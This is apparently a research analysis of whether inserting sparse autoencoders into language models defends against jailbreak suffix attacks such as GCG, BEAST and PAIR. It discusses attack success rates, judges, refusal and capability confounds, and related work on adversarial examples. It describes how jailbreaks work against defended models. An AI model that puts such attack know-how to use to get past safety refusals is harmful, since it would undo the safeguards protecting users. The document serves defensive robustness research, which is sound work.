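A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model resists attack. A model that refused every request, or answered every request with gibberish, would score 0%. Inserting an SAE changes how a model responds to all text, so part of the drop in attack success may have nothing to do with the attack. The possible explanations predict different behaviour on inputs with no suffix:

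| Explanation | Harmful requests without a suffix | Harmless requests | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more robust | No change | No change | No change |
| The model refuses more | Fewer harmful answers, more refusals | Some wrongly refused | Little change |
| The model's output is damaged | Fewer harmful answers, no more refusals | Worse answers | Lower scores |

More than one explanation can hold for the same model. Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and utility, but they did not benchmark general capability. Their main evidence on how models behave when not under attack is how often harmful requests succeed without an adversarial suffix.

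### What the attack adds

Inserting the SAE cut the average success rate of bare requests, those sent without an attack, from 30.9% to 16.0%. The rate fell on five of the six main models and rose on LLaMA-3.1 8B, from 18.8% to 26.1%. That rise is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The attack's gain is the success rate with GCG suffixes made for a model, minus the success rate with no suffix. The published rates give these gains, in percentage points:

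| Model | No suffix, plain | No suffix, defended | GCG's gain, plain | GCG's gain, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 39.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 47.7 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 22.0 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 30.7 | −11.9 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 21.5 | −4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| All requests pooled | 30.9% | 16.0% | 28.5 | 7.2 |

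With the SAE, GCG's success rate over all requests fell by 36.2 points, from 59.4% to 23.2%. The rate of harmful answers without an attack fell by 14.9 points, and the amount GCG added to that rate fell by the other 21.3. GCG added less on every model, which is some of the study's best evidence that the SAE does more than make models generally less willing or able to give harmful answers.

But the gain can also shrink when a model is no more robust. Suppose a fault replaces a random half of a model's answers with gibberish. If 30% of bare requests and 60% of attacked requests succeeded before the fault, 15% and 30% succeed after it. The gain has halved, from 30 percentage points to 15, although the attack works as well as before on the answers that weren't replaced.

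A fault like this lowers the rates with and without a suffix by the same factor. In the pooled results, the rate without a suffix fell to 52% of its old value, so uniform damage would have cut GCG's success from 59.4% to 30.8%. It actually fell to 23.2%. By this stricter measure, uniform damage leaves only 7.6 points of the 36.2-point drop unexplained, though the pooled figure combines models with very different results.

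Uniform damage to Mistral would give a success rate of 17.6% under attack, close to the measured 16.1%. Nearly nine-tenths of the drop also occurred without an attack, and GCG had added little to the success rate before the defense. Mistral's results are therefore almost no evidence of robustness, even though its GCG success rate fell more than three-fold.

Gemma-2 9B, by contrast, gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of bare requests (about four of 218) with the SAE, but GCG raised this to 38.1%. The defended model can evidently still write such answers, so it probably refused or deflected most of the bare requests. This looks more like an increased tendency to avoid answering than damage to the model, and GCG overcame much of that tendency.

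Whether the defense made Gemma-2 9B more robust depends on how GCG's effect is measured. GCG raised the attack success rate by 47.7 percentage points on the plain model and by 36.3 on the defended one. But it multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 8 on the plain model and about 34 on the defended one. On the other five models, GCG's effect was smaller with the defense on both measures.

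### What a negative gain means

On both defended LLaMA models, the attack was less successful with the suffix than without it. A model that ignored the suffix would have a gain of zero, so a negative gain is not a stronger form of robustness. The twenty strange tokens may confuse the model or lead it off the subject. BEAST's suffixes made the attack less successful even on most of the plain models.

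An attacker can always leave out the suffix, which gives a success rate of 26.1% on the defended LLaMA-3.1 8B, compared with 49.5% for GCG on the undefended model. On this comparison, the defense reduces attack success 1.9-fold, rather than the 3.5-fold calculated from GCG results alone. Counting negative gains from the suffix as zero raises the average gain across the six defended models from 7.2 to 10.0 points.

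The LLaMA-3.1 8B result still gives the hypothesis some support, because the defended model answered harmful requests without a suffix at least as readily as the undefended model did. General refusal and general damage to the model are therefore both poor explanations for GCG's failure. Either the SAE blocked the suffixes' usual effect, or GCG never found effective ones. A suffix of 20 random tokens would be a useful control. If random tokens also cut the success rate from 26% to about 14%, GCG's suffixes did no better than random ones.

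The depth experiments have the same problem. With an SAE at layer 5 of Gemma-2 9B, bare requests succeeded 12.2% of the time, but requests with transferred suffixes succeeded only 0.9% of the time. At layer 27 of LLaMA-3.1 8B, the rates were 23.9% and 6.0%. In both cases the suffixes made the requests less likely to succeed, so the low rates are weak evidence of how well the SAE would withstand a competent attacker.

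### How the judge affects the result

Saiyed and colleagues also tried 1,500 jailbreak prompts from three public collections and scored the answers with three judges. Two of the judges, HarmBench's classifier and WildGuard, are models that classify whether an answer is harmful. The third searches for stock refusals, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help, and counts every answer without one as a successful jailbreak.

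| Judge | Plain models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 96.9% |

With HarmBench as the judge, the SAE cuts harmful answers by about a third. With WildGuard, the cut is less than a tenth, and the phrase search shows no improvement. The 95% confidence intervals for the plain and defended models overlap for every judge. With HarmBench, they are 16.5% to 30.0% for the plain model and 9.2% to 22.7% for the defended model.

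Stock refusals appeared in about 4% of the plain models' answers and 3% of the defended models'. If harmful answers fell, as the HarmBench results indicate, the defended models must have given more answers that were neither harmful nor openly refused. These could be harmless replies, evasions or nonsense. This pattern fits damaged output better than extra refusals.

The hint is weak because a phrase search misses unusually worded refusals, and an SAE may well change a model's wording. It also conflicts with the GCG results on Gemma-2 9B, which point towards reluctance. Reading a few hundred answers would help more than adding another automatic judge. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote each answer could sort them into usable harmful answers, refusals, coherent but harmless replies, and nonsense.

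### What the reconstruction error does to behaviour

Early evidence suggests that the discarded error, e = h − ĥ, is not random noise, which later layers might largely ignore. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised a model's prediction loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

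In later work, the gap disappeared when researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Models seem especially sensitive to changes that resemble their own activations, as SAE errors do. The errors therefore change behaviour more than their size alone would suggest, but they are not uniquely harmful.

Engels and colleagues then tested how much of the error they could predict. They fitted a matrix B so that Bh came as close as possible to e, using SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. This linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and it tended to explain more for SAEs with fewer features or a lower L0. With r for the unpredictable remainder, the reconstruction is

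ĥ = h − Bh − r.

The term Bh is a fixed linear change that the SAE makes to every activation. Both Bh and r raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

A fixed change like this could alter refusals without affecting how the attack works. Suppose a model complies with a request when its activation along some direction exceeds 1, and the SAE always shrinks that direction by 30%. A request with no adversarial suffix that used to reach 1.2 now reaches 0.84, and the model refuses it. An attacker who finds a suffix that pushes the original activation to 1.5 gets 1.05 after the SAE, and the model complies. The model has become stricter with everyone, and raising the threshold from 1 to about 1.43 would have had the same effect.

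The SAE could also make the model refuse less often, by shrinking a direction that the model uses to recognize harmful requests. This might have happened on LLaMA-3.1 8B, if the rise there is real.

Researchers could test whether sparsity is needed to explain the drop in attack success rates by attacking a model that receives only h − Bh, a linear change with no sparse code. If this change lowered the rates about as much as the full SAE does, sparsity would not be needed. The test would be clean only if subtracting Bh did not completely remove any direction, which is probably the case because it rarely does so.

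### How much ability the model loses

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) provide the best available evidence on lost capability in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. They inserted a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) into each of three Gemma-2 models and ran standard tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

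| Model | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with SAE | HellaSwag, plain | HellaSwag, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% |

The losses are moderate. The smallest model lost about a fifth of its above-chance MMLU score, and the largest lost very little. A model that scores 64% on MMLU is still coherent, so damage of this size is unlikely to explain why bare requests to Gemma-2 9B almost stopped succeeding.

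However, multiple-choice tests may understate the damage to long answers. Each question requires only one correct choice, whereas a harmful answer that a judge would count as a successful attack may run to hundreds of tokens, and each poor token can make later ones worse.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found much greater damage in Llama-3-8B. The model's most likely next token was the same with and without an SAE 0.8% of the time when the SAE was at layer 4, 14.7% at layer 12, 36.2% at layer 20 and 67.0% at layer 30. One prompt contains the premises that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira plays the violin, and it ends partway through a sentence about Mira, just after "not completely". Without an SAE, the most likely next token was "silent". With an SAE at layer 12 it was an exclamation mark, and with one at layer 24 it was "silent".

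These figures probably exaggerate the damage in normal use, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest features in every SAE, even those trained differently. They also found that depth had little effect in GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. But if early SAEs do more damage in LLaMA models generally, that would help explain why early SAEs blocked transferred suffixes so well.

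### How easily the active features change

A robust model should respond similarly to inputs that mean nearly the same thing. Li tested whether SAE codes have this stability in Gemma-2 2B and 9B and an 8B Llama 3 model. The attack, adapted from GCG, changed a single token to try to alter which features were most active at the end of the text.

After one adversarial change to the input of Gemma-2 9B, only about 20% to 30% of the original top features remained. A targeted version of the attack nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted. Even a harmless edit, replacing one word with a synonym, left an overlap of only 66% to 73% with the original features.

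To check that the language models' own activations had hardly changed, Li trained simple classifiers on them to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the adversarial change, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less.

This weakens the argument that a sparse code filters out small manipulations, because the code changed while the broad content of the activation did not. But Li looked at which features were active, not at the reconstruction ĥ that a defended model would use. One feature can replace another with a similar direction and leave ĥ almost unchanged. Running the same classifiers on ĥ would show whether later layers still receive the information that a prompt is harmful.

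Unstable features could also explain why finished suffixes fail on a defended model. If a suffix depends on a precise combination of activations, replacing many of the active features may stop it from working. This instability would also make the defended model more erratic. Researchers could test this by rewording each harmful request several times and counting how often the model switches between complying and refusing.

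### A defence that uses the features without the bottleneck

CC-Delta, the steering defence by Assogba and colleagues, separates the usefulness of SAE features from the effect of a bottleneck. To choose which features to steer, they placed each harmful request inside several known jailbreak templates and compared the SAE features on the request's own words with and without the template. Features that shifted consistently became candidates for steering.

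The defence shifts these features back towards their values without a jailbreak. Because it also restores the reconstruction error, this amounts to adding a constant vector to h. If z is the original code and s the fixed shift, the new activation is

D(z + s) + c + e = (Dz + c + e) + Ds = h + Ds.

After calculating Ds, the researchers can turn off the SAE. A small change in h passes through in full, so the rank argument for bottlenecks predicts no protection.

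CC-Delta nevertheless made jailbreaks less successful on all four models tested: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tests used thirteen attacks: six templates, six methods of rewriting the request, and PAIR, in which a second language model uses the target's replies to revise the prompt over up to twenty turns. The defence learned from only five of the templates, but it also worked against the other attacks.

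Assogba and colleagues measured usefulness as well as safety, using MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction-following), and a rating of how fluently the model answered the original harmful requests. For each method, they set a limit on how far any of these three scores could fall, then chose the safest setting within that limit. This makes it much harder for a defence to score well on safety by damaging the model.

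Circuit Breakers, one of the rival defences, retrains a model so that its internal response to harmful content becomes unlike the original. It raised the safety scores, but on three of the four models the fluency rating fell almost to zero. The researchers would have missed this if they had measured only harm.

The closest comparison is with contrastive activation addition. It also adds a fixed vector at the same layer, but calculates it from the whole activation instead of selected SAE features. CC-Delta preserved usefulness better in 11 of 12 comparisons (three measures on four models) and tied in the other. Neither method has a bottleneck, so the advantage must come from a better choice of vector. When Assogba and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with SAE features but without their selection method, safety stayed high but usefulness collapsed.

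An SAE can therefore help defend a model just by identifying a direction in which to shift its activations. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, as Saiyed and colleagues did, also shifts them, because it discards the reconstruction error. If that error has a non-zero average on harmful requests, part of the SAE's effect is equivalent to adding a fixed vector. Researchers could calculate this average, subtract it from the plain model's activations and repeat the attacks. The CC-Delta results do not show that such a shift explains the GCG results, because none of the thirteen attacks tested used gradients to search for a suffix.

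### Comparing models that match before the attack

The most convincing test would compare an undefended and a defended model that are equally capable and refuse equally often when not under attack. Any difference under attack would then be hard to attribute to capability or a general tendency to refuse.

Researchers could partly separate robustness from other differences in behavior using existing results, because Saiyed and colleagues tested the defended and undefended models on the same requests. They could keep only the requests that both models refused without a suffix, then count how many of those requests each model answered harmfully when a GCG suffix was added. This would control for differences in the models' willingness to answer requests without a suffix, but not for differences in the quality of their answers.

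Researchers could match capability by repairing the defended model while keeping its bottleneck. Chen and colleagues froze the SAE and trained small additions to the language model's later layers to bring its predictions with the SAE closer to the original ones. Training on 15 million tokens of text removed 30% to 55% of the extra prediction loss. Gemma-2 9B's MMLU score rose from 64.2% to 65.7%. The layers before the SAE did not change, so the SAE's code was exactly as sparse as before.

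Attacking the model at several stages of the repair would help show whether the protection comes from the bottleneck, in which case it should survive as the model's ability returns, or from damage, in which case it should fade. The training text should contain no jailbreaks, or the repair might teach the model to be vulnerable again. Researchers should also attack the repaired model with the SAE removed, in case the additions affect refusals by themselves.

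Another way to repair the defended model is to adjust the SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short fine-tune on 25 million tokens lowers the added prediction loss, and that a very small adjustment to the SAE achieves more than half of the benefit. Adjusting the SAE changes its features, so the researchers would have to check that L0 stays the same. Neither method restores all of the lost ability, so researchers could also weaken the plain model slightly until its prediction loss matches the defended model's.

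Matching refusals is easier, because a fixed steering vector or a stricter system prompt can make a plain model refuse more. On Gemma-2 9B, the researchers would raise the plain model's refusals until only 1.8% of bare requests succeeded, as on the defended model, and check that both models refused the same share of harmless requests. They would then run GCG on both with the same budget, always letting the attacker omit the suffix. GCG succeeded 38.1% of the time on the defended model. A similar rate on the stricter plain model would mean that the SAE protects no better than a stricter refusal policy. A rate near the plain model's original 77.3% would be strong evidence that the bottleneck itself makes the model harder to attack.

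## Whether the bottleneck should be sparse, narrow or low in information

Some of the disagreement about bottlenecks arises because the word refers to different constraints. Saiyed and colleagues limit how many features of a wide code can be active. The superposition experiments limit how many dimensions a code has, Barsbey and colleagues study weights with a few dominant directions, and VIB and CEB penalize the information a code carries. Evidence that a narrow code reduces robustness is therefore compatible with evidence that a sparse code improves it.

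The table extends each account to all four constraints. Most researchers discuss only one or two, so several entries are inferences from the mechanisms they propose.

| Account | Wide sparse code | Narrow dense code | Low-rank weights | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer open directions (the bottleneck hypothesis) | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if the network drops fragile features first |
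| Hidden adversarial examples | Seems to help until attacks improve | No effect if the code is linear | No effect | Seems to help until attacks improve |
| Superposition | Helps if later layers read the code directly | Harms | Harms if it crowds features | No clear prediction |
| Compressible weights | No direct prediction | Harms if the weights keep their total norm | Harms at a fixed total norm | No clear prediction |
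| Test results so far | Attacks on language models succeed less often | Harm in toy networks, mixed results in image classifiers | Mostly harm | Small benefit at best under strong attacks |

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly for narrow dense codes. A linear code with 68 dimensions and an SAE with 68 active features both pass 68 directions at any one activation, so they should protect equally well if only the number of directions matters. Saiyed and colleagues did not test a narrow code.

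### Amplification by weights and by an SAE

Barsbey and colleagues' bound predicts harm when a layer's weights become more concentrated without becoming smaller overall. Adding an SAE after training doesn't change the language model's weights, so the bound for the model's own layers stays the same. The SAE has its own weights, but it is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, without holding the norm of those weights fixed. Suppose an SAE with 68 active features were a perfect projection that left 68 directions of a 3,584-dimensional activation unchanged and erased the others. Its nonzero singular values would all be 1, so its total norm would be √68 ≈ 8.2, compared with √3,584 ≈ 59.9 for a map that left every direction unchanged. Keeping the larger norm with only 68 directions would require stretching each of them 7.3-fold, which is the kind of amplification the bound describes. A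 projection avoids this because its norm falls with its rank.

Real SAEs are not perfect projections. If two active features have directions that overlap by 0.5, and the SAE encodes and decodes along the same directions, a change pointing halfway between them comes out 1.5 times as large. With a JumpReLU, a tiny change can make the reconstruction jump, so the amplification has no finite limit. An SAE could therefore have sensitive directions of its own, even though the theorem doesn't predict them. Researchers could check by computing the largest singular value of the SAE's Jacobian on ordinary and attacked prompts and, where the reconstruction jumps, by comparing the reconstructions themselves.

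### Interference after the SAE

The superposition account could support using a wide sparse code because it has a separate entry for each feature. In a narrow code, an attacker who raises one feature also disturbs the readings of the others. A wide sparse code would avoid this if later layers read its entries separately.

But an SAE does not pass its wide code to the later layers. Its decoder maps the features back into the original residual stream, which the later layers read with the same weights as before, so an accurate reconstruction leaves the downstream interference in place. In the example of five features arranged as a pentagon, an activation that contains only feature 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbouring feature. A perfect SAE would encode this activation as feature 1 alone but decode it to the same point in the plane, and the later layers would still read 0.31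 for each neighbour.

An SAE can still remove interference from weak features, because features below its threshold drop out. This may not help against an attacker who raises 200 features slightly so that their overlaps add up to a full unit of a target feature. The encoder receives the same activation as the rest of the model, including these overlaps, so it might discard the 200 small changes but falsely detect the target feature at full strength. Training can reduce the overlaps that matter most on ordinary text, but it can't remove all of them. With 16,384 features in 3,584 dimensions, the typical (root mean square) overlap between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction is at least 0.015, if the encoder measures each feature at its true strength.

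Assogba and colleagues say they steer SAE features because superposition means that changing one behaviour in the raw activation tends to disturb others. But their defence adds an ordinary vector to the residual stream, so it doesn't remove the interference that an attacker could exploit.

Even a network without interference can be vulnerable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network represented each number by sine and cosine waves along perpendicular directions. For the sum 0 + 0, a gradient attack caused an error with a perturbation of length 0.17. A perturbation built from the network's wave frequencies, without gradients, caused an error at length 0.22. Changing only a single input value required a length of 0.97.

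The same 2025 paper contains perhaps the closest test of a narrow bottleneck added after training. The researchers trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a narrow linear code and a new classifier. Accuracy on unaltered images was 81% with ten dimensions and 54% with two. The network also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under attack as the code narrowed, which did not happen in their 2026 version, where the whole network trained with the bottleneck in place. This may be because a network can adapt to a bottleneck during training, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

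When the researchers gave the 2025 attacks to the original transformer, its class scores shifted in a similar way but its answers stayed correct. The network was therefore already sensitive to these changes, and the narrow code left the classes closer together, so similar shifts could change the answer. This is the opposite of what happened when Saiyed and colleagues added SAEs to language models, which is a reason not to treat the two kinds of bottleneck as interchangeable.

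### The dimension of what a network accepts

A different argument for low dimension concerns the set of images that a network accepts as members of a class, not the network's internal code. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define the perceptual manifold of a class c as

PM(c) = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

Here D is the number of values in an image, each between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The manifold contains every image that the network places in the class with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like noise to a person.

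To sample the manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure the variance λ of many such samples along each principal direction and compute the participation ratio,

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

The participation ratio measures how evenly the manifold spreads across directions. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and D if the variance is equal in every direction. Strictly speaking, the manifold of any continuous classifier has all D dimensions even when the ratio is low, because a small enough change to an accepted image in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%.

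The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP showed a similar gap, and its manifold for a meaningless string of letters was about as large as its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom".

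Salvatore and colleagues argue that a manifold spread over nearly all of image space must lie close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term applies only if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image along its own directions.

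With D = 3,072, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. The radii in the simulation range from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3, so the second term is zero for d = 20 and about 11 for d = 3,060. The squared distance therefore falls from about 509 to 13. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3, so by this formula an attacker limited to such changes usually couldn't reach even the high-dimensional ellipsoid. The toy model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

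They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images lay farther from those manifolds. None of the networks had been trained to have small manifolds. In the most robust networks, a few classes had manifolds with participation ratios near 100, and some samples from these manifolds were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer.

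The confidence threshold may exaggerate the correlation. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A threshold of 90% is therefore much stricter for a robust network, which could make its manifold look smaller. Dividing all of a network's class scores by the same constant would change its confidence, and so its manifold, without changing its predicted classes. Repeating the comparison with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

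High dimension and robustness can also coexist. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. In a more extreme, constructed example, the first pixel value is always 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and a classifier checks only whether it exceeds 0.5. An attacker who may change each value by less than 0.5 can't fool this classifier. But if the classifier is confident on either side of 0.5, each class's manifold fills nearly half of image space and has a participation ratio of about 3,071. Photographs have no pixel that separates classes this way, which may be why dimension and robustness are related in practice.

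### Why a narrow code need not shrink the manifold

A narrow code may sound like a way to reduce the dimension of the manifold, but it can do the reverse. Suppose a linear map W compresses the D values of an image to m numbers, and the rest of the network uses only those m numbers. There are then at least D − m independent directions n for which Wn = 0, so

W(x + n) = Wx.

Moving an image x by n along any of these directions leaves the network's answer and confidence unchanged. The new image, x + n, is therefore on the same manifold as x, as long as every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. If an image has 3,072 values and the code has ten numbers, the manifold extends in at least 3,062 directions. Narrowing the code to two numbers raises this minimum to 3,070. In a deep network, the ignored directions can differ from image to image, but their number is similar.

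The same applies to activations inside a language model. An attacker can't change the answer by moving an activation along directions that an SAE blocks. But the answer also stays the same when the activation moves along those directions away from anything ordinary text produces. This is a weakness only if the blocked directions contain something that should change the answer.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied this weakness in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). In an invariance-based adversarial example, the input is altered so that the right answer changes but the network's answer doesn't, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

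They demonstrated the problem with an invertible ImageNet classifier, which outputs 1,000 class scores and a remainder that it doesn't use for classification. They combined the class scores of photograph A with the remainder of photograph B and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like photograph B but had exactly the class scores of photograph A. A gradient attack showed the same failure in an ordinary 152-layer network.

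Jacobsen and colleagues attribute networks' insensitivity to meaningful changes to the usual training objective, which doesn't encourage a network to use every feature that bears on the label. An information penalty could make this worse. Suppose an animal's shape and its fur are each enough to identify the species. A strict penalty then favours dropping one of them. If the network keeps only the fur, an attacker can change the shape into that of another animal without changing the prediction. VIB and CEB might then protect against small changes to fragile features while making the network insensitive to large, meaningful ones.

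A classifier can be too invariant even to changes inside a norm ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to be robust were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then tested an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. But changes of this size can turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with human labels on 60% of the images that an algorithm had altered and on only 12% of those that people had altered by hand.

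This problem is due as much to choosing too large a norm ball as to the classifier. A change of 8/255 rarely alters what a photograph shows, so the MNIST result provides little evidence about robustness at that size. The result is more relevant to language models, where no norm ball limits the attacker. An attacker could look for a harmful request that keeps its topic but loses its signs of harmful intent when it passes through the SAE. The suffix attacks in the 2026 study keep the request fixed, so they do not search for this kind of failure.

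### Whether robust training makes codes more compact

In networks that are already robust, Salvatore and colleagues found smaller manifolds, and Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. Both results suggest that robust training makes something in the network more compact, but neither study directly measured how wide or sparse the network's code needs to be.

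Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, study intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe a set of activations. They find that it is low in the early layers of vision models and of decoder models such as LLaMA, which generate text, and in the later layers of encoder models such as BERT, which mainly classify or retrieve text. Where activations occupy few of a layer's dimensions, a perturbation is more likely to push them out of the region that ordinary data occupies. The researchers argue that training on such "off-manifold" examples improves robustness, while training on examples that stay in the region improves accuracy on ordinary data.

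They therefore treat low intrinsic dimension as a guide to where adversarial training should apply its perturbations, not as evidence that a layer is already robust. This is compatible with Salvatore and colleagues' argument. Both attribute the vulnerability to the gap between the few dimensions that natural data occupies and the many in which a network will accept an input. This gap might also help explain why early SAEs blocked transferred suffixes so well in some language models, since an SAE trained on ordinary text could remove part of an off-manifold change. But early SAEs can also damage the model more.

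*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows that robustness can improve without changing how the network represents its input. Altinisik and colleagues froze BERT, perturbed its final representation and retrained only the classifier that takes it as input. On Yelp reviews, average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 8.0% to 75.9%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 97.0%. The method also improved safety filters. On one dataset, a BERT filter that had missed every harmful prompt with a GCG suffix detected all of them after retraining.

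The representation didn't change, so the gain can't come from a sparser or lower-dimensional code. However, gains this large from retraining only a classifier need stronger tests. Word-substitution attacks choose replacements by how much they change the model's confidence, and the new classifier's confidence may be less useful for choosing them.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse codes before and after fine-tuning. Its "adversarial" images are blurred or noisy photographs, not images that an attacker optimized. Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but it did not help with noise. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last transformer layer and compared each image's features with those of its corrupted version. The two sets of features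 were about as similar after fine-tuning as before.

This suggests that a network can learn to handle corrupted images better without its SAE features becoming more stable. It doesn't show whether robust codes are sparser, since one of the two kinds of SAE fixed the average number of active features at 32. Training against worst-case attacks may also change a network more than training on blur does.

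Even a consistent link between robust training and compact codes would not show that compact codes cause robustness. Suppose a network uses ten features, four robust and six fragile, and adversarial training leaves only the robust ones. Compressing the original network to four features would keep those most useful for ordinary accuracy, which might all be fragile, so the compressed network could have an equally small code but be much less robust. Testing whether compactness causes robustness requires experiments that impose a bottleneck and then attack the network.

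### Varying width, sparsity and rank separately

Besides an SAE's width and sparsity, researchers could vary its total rank, the number of dimensions that all its reconstructions together can span. SAEs usually have no limit on total rank. Researchers could limit it without changing width or sparsity by forcing all the decoder directions into a smaller subspace during training.

For Gemma-2 9B, seven SAEs would be enough for a first test:

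| What varies | Possible features | Active features per token | Total rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference) | 16,384 | 64 | 3,584 |
| Width | 4,096 or 65,536 | 64 | 3,584 |
| Sparsity | 16,384 | 16 or 256 | 3,584 |
| Total rank | 16,384 | 64 | 256 or 1,024 |

The SAEs should use a TopK encoder that applies its limit to each token separately, so that an attacker can't activate more features than the table allows. Researchers would then fine-tune the later layers of each defended model until all seven had about the same loss on ordinary text, and run adaptive attacks with restarts on each. The attacker could use a transferred suffix or none. With about 218 requests per model, a difference of less than ten percentage points could easily be due to chance, so a larger set of requests would be better.

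If protection depends on how many directions are open at each activation, the attack success rate should change with the number of active features and hardly at all with width or total rank. If attackers succeed mainly by switching between sets of active features, lowering the total rank should help too, because the different sets would reach less of the activation space. Under the superposition account, lowering the total rank should instead make attacks succeed more often, because it increases interference between features. Storing 16,384 features in 256 dimensions means 64 features per dimension, compared with fewer than five in the reference SAE. If all seven models resist attacks equally well once their losses match, the differences Saiyed and colleagues found between sparsity levels probably came from damage to the model.

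This experiment would still return every code to the residual stream. To test a wide code that later layers read directly, researchers could train two image classifiers with the same sparse code before the final layer. The final layer would read the features in one classifier, but in the other a decoder would first compress them into a few dimensions. If superposition is an important cause of adversarial examples, the classifier without the decoder should keep more of its accuracy under an attack that smooths over the jumps in the code.
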